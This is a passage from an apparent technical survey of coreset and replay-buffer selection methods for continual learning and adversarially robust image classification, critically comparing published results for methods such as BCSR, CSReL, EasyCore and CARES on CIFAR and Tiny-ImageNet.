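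The published results for each task have no error bars and probably come from single runs. Each task has 2,000 test images, so the accuracy from a single run is always a multiple of 0.05%. Of the 84 published accuracies, 83 are such multiples, while averages over three runs usually would not be. A separate chart does show the variation over three trials. In that chart, DERPLL leads influence scores by about two points with 100 images per class and by about three with fewer, so some of the gain is probably real.

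However, much of DERPLL's gain over random selection is on the newest task. Every method trains on all of that task's images, so a better coreset should mainly help the old tasks. After the last task, DERPLL's lead was 3.60 points on the new task and averaged about 2.8 points on the four old ones. After the second task, it was 4.10 points on the new task and 0.95 on the old one. Better exemplars might help a new task indirectly, but random variation between runs could also produce this pattern.

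The experiment uses one dataset and has no AutoAttack results. It also does not test DERPLL without distillation, so it cannot show how much of the robustness comes from the loss that all three methods share.

### Accuracies above joint training

Jia and colleagues describe their setting as class-incremental, but their accuracies are too high for that setting. Even with randomly selected examples, their learner reached 60.73% under PGD-20, whereas Mi and colleagues reached only 50.93% with joint adversarial training on the same dataset and the same kind of network. A learner that stores 100 images per old class should not outperform one that trains on all the data at once.

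Chen and colleagues' results offer an even closer comparison, because the two papers share an author, Sijia Liu, and nearly the same set-up. Both use five random two-class tasks, a ResNet-18, 100 stored images per class, and attacks with the same limit and numbers of steps. Chen and colleagues reached 40.39% with joint adversarial training. Their best continual learner reached 40.15%, but needed thousands of outside images per class.

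A weak attack cannot explain the difference, because accuracy on clean images is also too high. Random selection in the DERPLL experiment scored 76.66% on clean images even with adversarial training, while Chen and colleagues' basic replay model scored 66.20% with ordinary training.

The most likely explanation is that the test let the model choose only between the two classes of each task, as in the task-incremental setting, but Jia and colleagues don't say whether it did. Mi and colleagues' task-incremental results are closer to theirs. With adversarial training and 200 exemplars, X-DER scored 80.80% on clean images and 60.83% under PGD-20.

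The three selection rules were tested in the same way, so the comparison is still valid. But if the test was task-incremental, the results do not show whether a better coreset stops new classes from dominating old ones, which selection alone failed to do in Mi and colleagues' experiments.

### Later bilevel selectors

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the search requires. *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (2022) describes PBCS, which gives each example a probability of selection. It samples subsets, trains a model on each, and adjusts the probabilities according to how well the models perform. This avoids differentiating through training but requires training many models.

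Hao, Ji and Liu (2023), in *Bilevel Coreset Selection in Continual Learning*, return to gradients with a method called BCSR. It learns a probability distribution w over the examples in each incoming batch and then samples K exemplars from it. The outer level minimises

$$\sum_{i} \ell_i(\theta^{*}(w)) - \lambda \cdot (\text{smoothed sum of the } K \text{ largest } w_i)$$

The second term rewards distributions that concentrate on about K examples. Without it, the weights might spread over the whole batch, and sampling from them would be close to random selection. The smoothing averages over small random changes to w so the term has a usable gradient.

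BCSR still needs $H^{-1}\nabla g$, but approximates it without inverting $H$. The function $\tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Hv - v^{\top}\nabla g$ has its minimum at $v = H^{-1}\nabla g$, so BCSR takes a few gradient steps towards that minimum. Three steps were enough in most of the experiments. Selection took at least 58% less time than with the greedy coreset.

On a balanced, task-incremental version of Split-CIFAR-100, BCSR reached 61.60% clean accuracy, against 59.39% for the greedy coreset and 58.99% for random selection. In Hao and colleagues' ablations, sampling without optimising the distribution lowered accuracy by 3.23 points and removing the second term lowered it by only about 0.6, so most of the gain came from the bilevel search. But Shanbhag and colleagues reached 61.59% on the same balanced stream by choosing exemplars that cover the feature space of a frozen, pretrained network, so the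 search may not be necessary.

### Reducible loss

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning*, argue that influence scores tend to favour ambiguous or mislabelled examples. Such examples keep a high loss even after training on the full dataset, so they make up a large share of the outer loss, and adding them to the subset appears to reduce it. Their alternative, CSReL, works as follows:

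1. Train a "holdout" model on all of the task's data.
2. Train a second model on the subset chosen so far.
3. Score each remaining example by its loss under the second model minus its loss under the holdout model.
4. Add the examples with the highest scores and repeat from step 2.

An example scores highly if its loss is high under a model trained on the subset but low under a model trained on the full data. A mislabelled image of a truck should have a high loss under both models, so its score should be low. RAER should also exclude many mislabelled images, because it rejects any image that the network misclassifies at five or more of the ten attack steps. Unlike RAER, CSReL also skips easy images that the subset already covers.

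The subtraction doesn't always remove outliers. In the five-number example, a subset containing only 2 has a loss of 49 on the number 9, while the full data give a loss of 36. The number 9 therefore scores 13 and the number 3 scores only 1, so CSReL would add 9, just as the greedy method does. A holdout network could also memorise wrong labels, which would lower its loss on them and raise their scores. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone cannot separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones, but report that the step-by-step procedure largely does.

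CSReL needs no gradients to score an example. Choosing 200 images from CIFAR-10 took about 740 seconds plus 350 to train the holdout model, while computing the kernel for the greedy coreset took over 4,000 seconds. These are Tong and colleagues' class-incremental results on clean images, with 200 exemplars and standard deviations over several runs:

| | Split-CIFAR-10 | Split-CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
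| Random selection | 37.05% ± 3.06 | 13.82% ± 1.31 |
| Greedy coreset | 37.68% ± 2.63 | 15.04% ± 0.48 |
| PBCS | 38.37% ± 1.01 | 16.20% ± 0.27 |
| BCSR | 38.14% ± 3.64 | 15.11% ± 1.24 |
| CSReL | 38.97% ± 2.61 | 17.48% ± 0.21 |
| CSReL, also accounting for earlier tasks | 39.82% ± 0.83 | 18.47% ± 0.17 |

On CIFAR-10, the best method is less than three points above random selection, and most differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The gains on CIFAR-100 are clearer. But when Tong and colleagues used a streaming version of CSReL to fill the buffer for ER, accuracy on Split-CIFAR-100 rose only from 14.18% to 15.35%. With random storage, switching from ER to DER++ raised accuracy to 26.27%.

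### No tests under attack

The main experiments on BCSR and CSReL do not include attacks on the trained model. Hao and colleagues tested BCSR on balanced, imbalanced and mislabelled data, and Tong and colleagues tested CSReL on clean and mislabelled data. *Tuning-Free Bilevel Optimization* (2024) applies newer solvers to BCSR's selection problem but reports only average accuracy and forgetting. GSS and ASER failed under adversarial training, so success on clean images may not carry over to robustness.

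Adding an attack to the selection objective would remove much of the saving in computation. CSReL is fast because it scores an image with one forward pass through each model. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes before the loss can be measured. In BCSR or DERPLL, the outer level would have to attack the examples again each time the inner model changed.

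## Coresets for robust training when all the data are available

Coresets are also useful when the full dataset remains available. Adversarial training is slow because it attacks every image in every epoch, so training on a subset saves time. Unlike BCSR and CSReL, two methods choose such subsets for robustness. One picks a subset whose gradient under attack matches that of the full dataset, and chooses again as training goes on. The other ranks the images once and keeps the easiest. A replay buffer is more constrained because the learner must choose examples while it still has a task's data and can't return to that data later.

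### Matching the gradient under attack

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a weighted subset that pushes the network's weights in the same direction as the full dataset does:

$$\min_{S,\gamma}\ \Big\|\sum_{i \in V} \nabla_\theta \Phi_i(\theta) - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j \nabla_\theta \Phi_j(\theta)\Big\| \quad \text{where} \quad \Phi_i(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

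V is the full dataset, S the coreset and γ the weights of its examples. If the two sums agree, a training step on the coreset has the same effect as a step on all the data. Unlike bilevel selection, this method doesn't require training a model to judge a subset.

The loss Φ is a maximum over attacks, and by Danskin's theorem its gradient is the ordinary gradient evaluated at the worst-case input. That input shifts as the weights change, but at the maximum this has no first-order effect on the loss. In the earlier example with five numbers, suppose the model is at θ = 3 and an adversary can shift the number 9 by up to 4. The worst case is 13, where the squared loss has a gradient of 2(3 − 13) = −20. At the unaltered 9 the gradient is only −12, so a subset chosen to match clean gradients isn't matching the gradients that robust training uses. For neural networks the result is approximate, because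 PGD may not find the worst case and the theorem's conditions need not hold.

The procedure is:

1. Train on the full dataset for an initial period.
2. Attack every training image and compute the gradient of the loss in the network's last layer.
3. Build the coreset greedily. The solver GradMatch repeatedly adds the candidate that best fits the remaining error and readjusts all the weights.
4. Run adversarial training on the weighted coreset, usually for 20 epochs, then return to step 2.

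The learner returns to step 2 because the match holds only at the network weights where it was computed. Suppose four images have gradients A = (2, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1, 1), which add up to (5, 2). A coreset of image A with weight 1.5 and image D with weight 2 gives the same sum. Some epochs later, the network has learned A and D, so their gradients are zero, but those of B and C are unchanged. The gradients of the full data now add up to (2, 1), while the coreset's sum is zero. *Adaptive Second Order Coresets for Data-efficient Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related weakness, that two examples can have similar gradients at one point in training but very different curvature, so their gradients soon diverge.

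Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a bound for convex losses. After T steps, the lowest loss reached exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Gamma_t$$

where Γ is the mismatch between the two gradients at step t, Δ limits how far the weights are from the best ones and σ limits the size of the gradients. The first term shrinks with longer training. The second is proportional to the average mismatch, so it stays large if the coreset keeps matching badly.

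### Time saved and accuracy lost

The following results on CIFAR-10 use GradMatch to select half the training set. The test attack is PGD with 50 steps, ten random restarts and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. WideResNet is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES, all data | 85.41% | 44.19% | 344 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES, coreset | 83.07% | 41.52% | 179 |
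| ResNet-18, adversarial training, all data | 83.14% | 41.39% | 293 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training, coreset | 80.67% | 45.23% | 148 |
| WideResNet, 120 epochs, all data | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| WideResNet, 120 epochs, coreset | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
| WideResNet, 60 epochs, all data | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| WideResNet, 60 epochs, coreset | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

The coreset roughly halves the training time and lowers clean accuracy by two to three points. On SVHN, training with 30% of the data was about three times as fast.

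In one case, the coreset gave better robustness than the full data, by 3.84 points. Fewer updates may explain the gain. With WideResNet, halving the number of epochs on the full data raised robust accuracy from 45.49% to 48.86%, so the longer run had probably overfitted to its attacks, and a coreset also reduces the number of updates. The shorter full-data run was also better than the 120-epoch coreset run on every measure, including time. A coreset is still useful when combined with shorter training, since it halves the time again at the same robust accuracy.

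Choosing a new coreset more often helps a little. In the 60-epoch runs, GradMatch reached 48.98% when it chose a new coreset every ten epochs, 49.12% every five and 49.77% every epoch. Choosing every epoch took 11% longer than choosing every ten.

Dolatabadi and colleagues left AutoAttack out of their main results and used it only on networks trained with a different method, which limits attacks by a learned measure of visual similarity. For these networks, a 40% coreset lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 37.96% to 34.11%. Accuracy fell by about half as much, 1.93 points, on average across the four kinds of attack that the networks had not trained against.

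### EasyCore and the input gradient norm

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, choose the subset only once. Their method, EasyCore, scores each image by its average input gradient norm (AIGN):

$$\text{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\nabla_x \ell_i(x, y)\big\|_2$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss under the network saved after epoch i of N. The gradient is taken with respect to the image's pixel values rather than the network's weights, so its size measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the image. EasyCore trains one network on all the data, computes each image's score from the saved copies, and keeps the images with the lowest scores.

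Suppose one ship image has norms of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over four epochs, and another has 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Their AIGNs are 0.3 and 0.7. The network learned the first ship quickly, so EasyCore prefers it. Averaging also helps because, as *Towards Sustainable Learning* (2023) notes, an example's gradient at any single point in training can be very noisy.

For a single image, the gradient's norm is directly linked to how much an attack can raise the loss. An attacker who moves every colour value by ε in the harmful direction raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, that sum is at most √3,072 ≈ 55 times the norm. At ε = 8/255, the loss therefore rises by at most about 1.7 times the norm, provided the loss is close to linear over that distance. It may not be, because a very confident network has tiny gradients even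 for images that a larger change would push across the decision boundary.

Getting from robust images to a robust model takes a further step. Ramesh and colleagues argue that hard images, which are often atypical or mislabelled, force the network to bend its decision boundary closer to easy images. In a two-dimensional toy dataset of 1,200 points, a network trained on the easiest 720 had a visibly smoother boundary. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the easiest 60% of images resisted attacks on easy images better than one trained on a random 60%, and this held for test images too.

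A smooth boundary can still be in the wrong place, because the subset contains few of the atypical images needed to position it correctly. With ordinary training on 20% of CIFAR-10, EasyCore's clean accuracy was 77.40%, compared with 84.56% for random selection.

### Where the gains come from

Ramesh and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with PGD-20. The table gives robust accuracy for different subset sizes:

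| | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, random | 44.63% | 54.53% | 49.82% | 49.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, EasyCore | 46.66% | 51.71% | 52.12% | 56.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training, random | 16.53% | 29.33% | 25.78% | 24.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training, EasyCore | 18.86% | 34.43% | 33.27% | 31.88% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, random | 23.83% | 36.27% | 42.46% | 46.27% |
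| CIFAR-10, TRADES, EasyCore | 28.41% | 38.71% | 44.50% | 48.01% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, random | 7.04% | 14.05% | 19.15% | 22.40% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, EasyCore | 11.94% | 19.90% | 23.52% | 25.53% |

The headline gain of 7 points under ordinary training comes from CIFAR-100 at 60%. Craig, which matches clean gradients, came closest there with 24.80%. The other two competitors, k-centre greedy and Moderate, choose images by their position in feature space. The gain of 5 points under TRADES is measured only against random selection, on 20% of CIFAR-100.

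The figures for ordinary training are weak evidence of robustness because the attack limit was 8/2550, a tenth of the usual one. On the scale from 0 to 255, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 0.8, less than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. At the usual limit, an ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy to compare. With randomly chosen subsets of CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 29.33% to 24.45% when the subset grew from 20% to 60% of the data. Fitting less data therefore seems to help against such a small attack, regardless of which images are left out, and EasyCore may benefit from the same effect.

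The TRADES results are much more convincing. The test attack used the full 8/255, robust accuracy rose with subset size as expected, and EasyCore led at all eight subset sizes by more than the spread between runs. On ImageNet-100, however, a 100-class set of larger photographs, with attacks limited to 4/255, it was 3.20 points ahead with 5% of the data but 1.10 points behind with 40%.

None of these tests used AutoAttack. Some of the gain under TRADES would probably remain if they had, because EasyCore changes only which images the network is trained on and adds nothing that would obscure gradients. The gains under ordinary training are less likely to remain, because a network trained for 300 epochs on easy images is likely to be extremely confident, and PGD with the cross-entropy loss tends to miss adversarial examples for such networks.

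The smallest subset was 5%, or 2,500 images, while a buffer of 200 images holds 0.4% of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, 5% is only 25 images per class, about what the small buffer holds per old class in the last task of Split-CIFAR-10. EasyCore led by 4.90 points in that setting, which is the closest these experiments come to a small buffer.

### Easy examples when data are scarce

Earlier work on choosing training data mostly kept the hardest examples, on the grounds that a network learns little from easy ones. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that the better choice depends on how much data there is to begin with. They studied a perceptron, the simplest linear classifier, in this way:

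1. A "teacher" perceptron labels P random points in N dimensions.
2. A briefly trained "probe" gives each point a margin, which is large if the point lies well on the correct side of the probe's boundary.
3. A new perceptron trains on only a fraction of the points, either those with the smallest margins (hard) or those with the largest (easy).

When P/N was large, keeping the hard points gave a much lower error than random selection. When P/N was small, keeping the hard points was worse than random selection, and keeping the easy ones worked better. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones supply the detail. A learner with little data has not yet found the rough boundary, so it overfits to the detail. A ResNet-18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

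This could explain part of EasyCore's success. Sorscher and colleagues measured ordinary test error, so the comparable figure for EasyCore is clean accuracy. On 20% of CIFAR-10, choosing easy images lowered clean accuracy by 7.16 points under ordinary training but raised it by 1.11 points under TRADES. Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust learning needs many more images, so the same dataset may be plentiful for ordinary training but scarce for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, the gain in clean accuracy under TRADES was 4.40 points.

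With ordinary training on 60% of CIFAR-10, keeping easy images lowered clean accuracy by 3.73 points but raised robust accuracy by 6.60 points. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that data were plentiful, so scarcity can't explain the gain in robustness, which must come from a smoother boundary or from the attack being so small. Ramesh and colleagues also varied only the fraction of data kept, whereas in the theory the best strategy also depends on the size of the original dataset. A small subset is therefore not enough reason by itself to choose easy examples.

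There is at least good reason not to keep the hardest images in a replay buffer, because they did much worse than random ones in Borsos and colleagues' experiments. The theory also shows that keeping hard examples requires an accurate ranking. If the probe's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the teacher's and data are abundant, keeping less than 24% of the examples gains nothing.

### What a continual learner can still compute

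Gradient matching suffers most in a stream. In the four-image example, the learner could repair its coreset only by going back to B and C, which a continual learner would have discarded. Ramesh and colleagues' comparison shows how much depends on this. They ran the method of Dolatabadi and colleagues with the Craig solver and TRADES, without the initial training on all the data. These are robust accuracies with 5% of the images:

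| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 23.83% | 7.04% |
| Gradient matching, chosen once | 26.18% | 5.54% |
| Gradient matching, re-chosen every 20 epochs | 30.74% | 7.81% |
| EasyCore, chosen once | 28.41% | 11.94% |

Re-choosing the subset during training added 4.56 points on CIFAR-10, which put gradient matching ahead of EasyCore. Without re-choosing, gradient matching did worse than random selection on CIFAR-100 and, at all three larger subset sizes, on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the initial training puts the method at a disadvantage, but a buffer whose contents are fixed at the end of each task resembles the setting in the "chosen once" row.

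*Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (Balles, Zappella and Archambeau, 2022) handles discarded data in ordinary training by computing each example's gradients at a few random initialisations of the network instead of its current weights. These gradients never change, so the learner can keep a running sum over all the examples it has seen and match the buffer to that sum after each batch. This method would not work well for robust training, because an attack on an untrained network reveals little about the weaknesses of the trained one. *GCR* (Tiwari, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2022) matches gradients at the current weights, but the learner cannot recompute those for discarded examples.

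Another drawback of matching at the end of a task is that the network has by then learned most of the images, so their gradients are close to zero and the few it has failed to learn dominate the sum. *Towards Sustainable Learning* recommends dropping learned examples from selection for this reason. This is sensible when the examples remain available, but a continual learner will start to forget them in the next task.

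EasyCore's score is easier to carry over to continual learning. It needs a whole training run, but a learner that makes 50 passes over each task already does one. The learner could add up the norms as it trains, using one extra forward and backward pass per image in each epoch, on top of the ten in the attack. It would store one number per image until the task ends. If the learner sees the stream only once, it has no norms from repeated passes to average.

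*Finding the Muses* (2025) describes a similar method by Garg and Roy that needs only the final network. It keeps the images with the lowest loss curvature, which it estimates by comparing the loss at an image with the loss at slightly shifted copies. Each comparison takes two forward passes and one backward pass. With ten comparisons per image, this would add about 2% to the backward passes of a 50-epoch adversarial training run. Measuring the distance to the decision boundary with PGD would take far more computation. For ImageNet, according to *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), it takes more than half the computation needed to train the scoring network.

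Neither score can account for future classes. In a task with only aeroplanes and cars, a car that looks like a truck may count as easy because there are no trucks to confuse it with. Ramesh and colleagues computed AIGN on all of CIFAR-10, which includes the trucks that make such a car hard. Shanbhag and colleagues avoid dependence on the classes seen so far by selecting examples in a frozen feature space, without using the learner's losses or gradients.

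A buffer would also need safeguards that matter less when 60% of the data are kept. Every score that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet amplified class imbalance, so the learner should rank images within each class. They also found that the easiest images look very similar, and storing twenty near-copies of one ship would waste most of that class's share of the buffer. Rejecting the hardest images and drawing at random from the rest would avoid this.

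RAER, the rule by Mi and colleagues, is the closest test of an easy-first rule in a replay buffer, though it uses attack steps instead of gradient norms. On its own, it improved robustness only when the model was given the task each image came from. This is less encouraging than EasyCore's results, where the network trained on all the classes together and did not have to retain old classes while learning new ones.

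## Choosing varied examples from imbalanced and mislabelled streams

Most of the experiments so far used correct labels and equal numbers of images per class. Aljundi and colleagues point out that a random buffer may miss rare classes altogether. If 10 of the 10,000 images in a stream belong to a rare class, a random buffer of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. Rules that favour variety are more likely to keep images from the rare class, but also mislabelled images, such as a truck labelled "ship".

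### How CARES fills the buffer

CARES, the method by Shanbhag and colleagues, measures variety in the feature space of a frozen network that was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The learner is a separate network, and its losses and gradients play no part in the selection. For each task, CARES works as follows:

1. While the learner trains, reservoir sampling keeps a temporary "staging pool" of the task's images. With a buffer of 100, the pool holds 200.
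2. When the task ends, CARES merges the pool with the old buffer, and the frozen network turns every candidate into a feature vector of length 1.
3. CARES divides the buffer's slots equally among all classes seen so far. Any slots left over from the division go to the classes with the most candidates, and a class with fewer candidates than slots keeps them all.
4. Within each class, CARES picks the candidates that best cover the class, with less weight on isolated and redundant ones. It then empties the pool.

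Equal slots protect only the classes that reach the staging pool. If 10 of a task's 2,000 images belong to a rare class, a pool of 200 has a 35% chance of missing that class.

The scoring in step 4 comes from Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025), in *SubZeroCore*, who designed it for datasets that are available in full. For each candidate i, let $r_i$ be the distance to its κ-th nearest neighbour in the same class. With μ as the mean of these distances and σ as their standard deviation, the density score is

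$$s_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{(r_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The score is highest for candidates whose surroundings are about as crowded as the average. It is low for isolated images, which may be errors, and also for images in very crowded regions, which tend to be near-copies of one another. CARES then looks for the subset S that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_{i}\max_{j\in S}\big[s_j\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big]$$

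where z is a feature vector and sim is cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. Each candidate, chosen or not, contributes its similarity to the exemplar that represents it best, multiplied by that exemplar's density score.

CARES builds S greedily, adding whichever candidate raises F most. Each addition raises F less as S grows, and for functions of this kind the greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible F. This guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of the trained model.

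The neighbour number κ depends on how many of the N candidates the class may keep. If that number is m, then κ is the smallest k for which

$$1-\prod_{q=1}^{k}\frac{N-m-q}{N-q}\ \ge\ \gamma$$

The left side is the chance that m random picks include at least one of a candidate's k nearest neighbours. The CIFAR-100 experiments used a target γ of 0.4.

### A five-point example

Suppose a class has N = 5 candidates and m = 2 slots. For simplicity, the feature vectors have only two dimensions, so an angle describes each one. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. This exceeds 0.4, so κ is 1 and only the nearest neighbour counts.

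| Candidate | Angle | Distance to nearest neighbour | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 4° | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| C | 30° | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| D | 54° | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| E | 110° | 0.94 | 0.22 |

A and B are near-copies and E is isolated. C alone gives F = 3.83, the highest value for any single candidate, so CARES selects it first. Adding D then raises F by 0.47, adding E raises it by 0.04, and adding A or B doesn't raise it. The buffer keeps C and D.

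Without the density scores, the method would still choose C first, but it would then choose E, which would add 0.83 compared with 0.47 for D. Excluding E keeps an error out of the buffer if E is a mislabelled truck, but loses the only example of an unusual viewing angle if E is a real ship, and the density score cannot distinguish these cases.

Moser and colleagues warn that the formula for κ becomes unreliable with only tens or hundreds of candidates. The CIFAR-100 experiments are in that range, because a pool of 200 images from five classes has about 40 per class. CARES keeps 20 of the 40 after the first task, when κ is 1, and only 2 after the nineteenth, when κ is 9.

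By then the buffer has 100 slots for 95 classes, so most classes have only one exemplar and no room for variety. When a class has one slot, the coverage rule favours a typical image. When an old class is cut from two exemplars to one, the two scores are always tied, so the choice is arbitrary.

### Two rules based on gradients

Shanbhag and colleagues compared CARES with several selectors that depend on the learner, including the bilevel method BCSR and two that use gradients. GCR, by Tiwari and colleagues, uses gradient matching as Dolatabadi and colleagues do for their coresets, but on unattacked images. It chooses exemplars whose weighted gradient matches that of the old buffer and a pool of candidates from the new task. New candidates have a weight of 1, while old exemplars keep their weights from the previous round, so an exemplar with a weight of 30 stands in for images that the learner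 has discarded. A penalty discourages very large weights, which could make the network overfit to a few exemplars. GCR also gives every class the same number of slots.

OCS is the work of Yoon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Coreset Selection for Rehearsal-based Continual Learning*. They trained a network on handwritten digits, updated it once on a single CIFAR-10 image, and repeated this with 1,000 different images. Some images caused far more forgetting of the digits than others. OCS therefore selects images before the learner trains on them, adding up three scores for each image in an incoming batch:

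- similarity: how closely its gradient matches the batch's average gradient;
- diversity: how little its gradient resembles those of the other images in the batch;
- affinity: how well its gradient agrees with those of the exemplars from earlier tasks.

The first two scores, similarity and diversity, tend to favour different examples. Adding the diversity score can normally change the ranking by similarity only because the gradients differ in length.

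### Results on untidy streams

The main experiments were task-incremental, with 20 tasks, a single pass over the data and three runs. The buffer held 100 images for Split-CIFAR-100 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, an average of one per class by the end. These are final accuracies on unaltered images:

| | CIFAR-100, balanced | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | CIFAR-100, wrong labels | Tiny-ImageNet, balanced | Tiny-ImageNet, imbalanced | Tiny-ImageNet, wrong labels |
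|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 58.99% | 44.73% | 58.76% | 42.11% | 37.07% | 37.14% |
| OCS | 52.57% | 46.54% | 51.77% | 41.29% | 35.09% | 35.36% |
| GCR | 58.73% | 44.48% | 58.72% | 41.45% | 36.08% | 37.46% |
| BCSR | 61.60% | 47.30% | 60.70% | 44.13% | 38.59% | 40.72% |
| CARES | 61.52% | 54.88% | 62.12% | 49.49% | 42.94% | 49.37% |

CARES ties with BCSR on balanced CIFAR-100 (the paper gives its accuracy as both 61.52% and 61.59%) and leads everywhere else. It leads by 7.58 points on imbalanced CIFAR-100 and 8.65 on mislabelled Tiny-ImageNet. Its 1.42-point lead on mislabelled CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence of robustness, because wrong labels lowered even uniform sampling's accuracy by only 0.23 points there.

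*Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* reports that the greedy coreset fails on imbalanced and mislabelled data, while its own method, PBCS, finds good subsets. In this later comparison on imbalanced CIFAR-100, however, PBCS scored 39.87%, below both the greedy coreset (43.80%) and uniform sampling.

CARES is also faster than GCR, BCSR and OCS. A complete run on Tiny-ImageNet took 0.39 hours, while GCR took 2.3 times as long, BCSR 6.8 times and OCS 8.8 times. Most of the saving comes from not using the learner's gradients, since simply clustering the images by their features, which also avoids them, took 0.41 hours.

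None of these experiments measured resistance to adversarial attack. Moser and colleagues call one of their tests data poisoning, but they changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, not the images themselves. Their method was among the three least affected. The results for GSS and ASER suggest that CARES would need its own test under attack.

### How much comes from equal slots

Shanbhag and colleagues also tested the parts of CARES separately on Split-CIFAR-100:

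| | Balanced | Imbalanced | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 58.99% | 44.73% | 58.76% |
| Random choice, equal slots | 59.50% | 52.89% | 59.37% |
| Coverage, no equal slots | 59.83% | 46.29% | 61.36% |
| Coverage and density, no equal slots | 59.77% | 46.72% | 60.71% |
| Coverage, equal slots | 60.04% | 55.12% | 61.37% |
| CARES: coverage and density, equal slots | 61.52% | 54.88% | 62.12% |

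On the imbalanced stream, giving each class equal slots and filling them at random raises accuracy from 44.73% to 52.89%. This is 80% of the total gain and 5.59 points more than BCSR achieves. The method needs only a count of each class and no pretrained network. Choosing by coverage within each class adds about two points. The density score adds nothing on the imbalanced stream, and its gains on the other two streams are no larger than the variation between runs.

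With wrong labels, the pattern is different. Equal slots add only 0.61 points, while coverage adds two or more with or without them.

GCR doesn't fit this account, since it also gives each class equal slots but scored no better than uniform sampling on the imbalanced stream. The version in this comparison may have left out the equal division, or the learners may not have been trained in the same way. The scores for BCSR, the greedy coreset and uniform sampling match those Hao and colleagues published in 2023, so Shanbhag and colleagues probably copied them rather than repeating the runs. For CARES, they chose the learning rate and other settings separately for each kind of stream. In *Tuning-Free Bilevel Optimization*, BCSR's accuracy ranged from 56.25% to 59.42% when only its learning rates changed, with one run per setting.

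The forgetting scores also suggest a difference in training. On Split-CIFAR-100, CARES forgot more than BCSR on every stream, though its scores vary a lot between runs: 11.1 points against 5.1 with balanced classes, 8.2 against 2.2 with imbalanced classes and 11.0 against 5.9 with wrong labels. Adding forgetting to final accuracy roughly estimates the learner's best accuracy on each task, which is about 63% for CARES and 50% for BCSR on the imbalanced stream.

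A better buffer should mainly slow the decline from that peak, so a peak 13 points higher suggests that the CARES learner was better at learning new tasks. Balanced replay may explain part of the difference by improving performance on rare classes after their task has ended.

Equal slots still help when the copied scores are set aside. Among the variants that Shanbhag and colleagues appear to have run themselves, adding equal slots to coverage raised accuracy on imbalanced data from 46.29% to 55.12%.

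### Small buffers and the pretrained network

The advantage of CARES is less clear when the learner doesn't know which task an image comes from. Shanbhag and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in the class-incremental setting, with 15 runs each:

| | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 2,000 | CIFAR-100, 200 | CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 | Tiny-ImageNet, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
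| ER | 32.63% | 49.31% | 11.72% | 20.78% | 4.36% | 11.30% |
| GCR | 42.26% | 52.30% | 14.88% | 22.47% | 6.19% | 11.83% |
| DER | 38.26% | 49.90% | 10.68% | 24.83% | 4.81% | 15.97% |
| CARES | 40.26% | 54.88% | 14.28% | 25.17% | 6.60% | 15.67% |

With 200 exemplars, GCR does better than CARES on two of the three datasets, although the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With 2,000 exemplars, CARES does better than GCR on all three, but DER, which adds distillation to random storage, does about as well as CARES on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that using signals from the learner to choose exemplars may work better when the buffer is very small.

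Buffer size matters more than selection here. On CIFAR-100, ER with 2,000 random exemplars scores about six points higher than any of these methods with 200. The task-incremental scores also overstate how much a small buffer preserves. In one series of CARES runs on CIFAR-100 with 200 exemplars, accuracy was 63.60% when the learner chose among a task's five classes but 9.83% when it chose among all 100.

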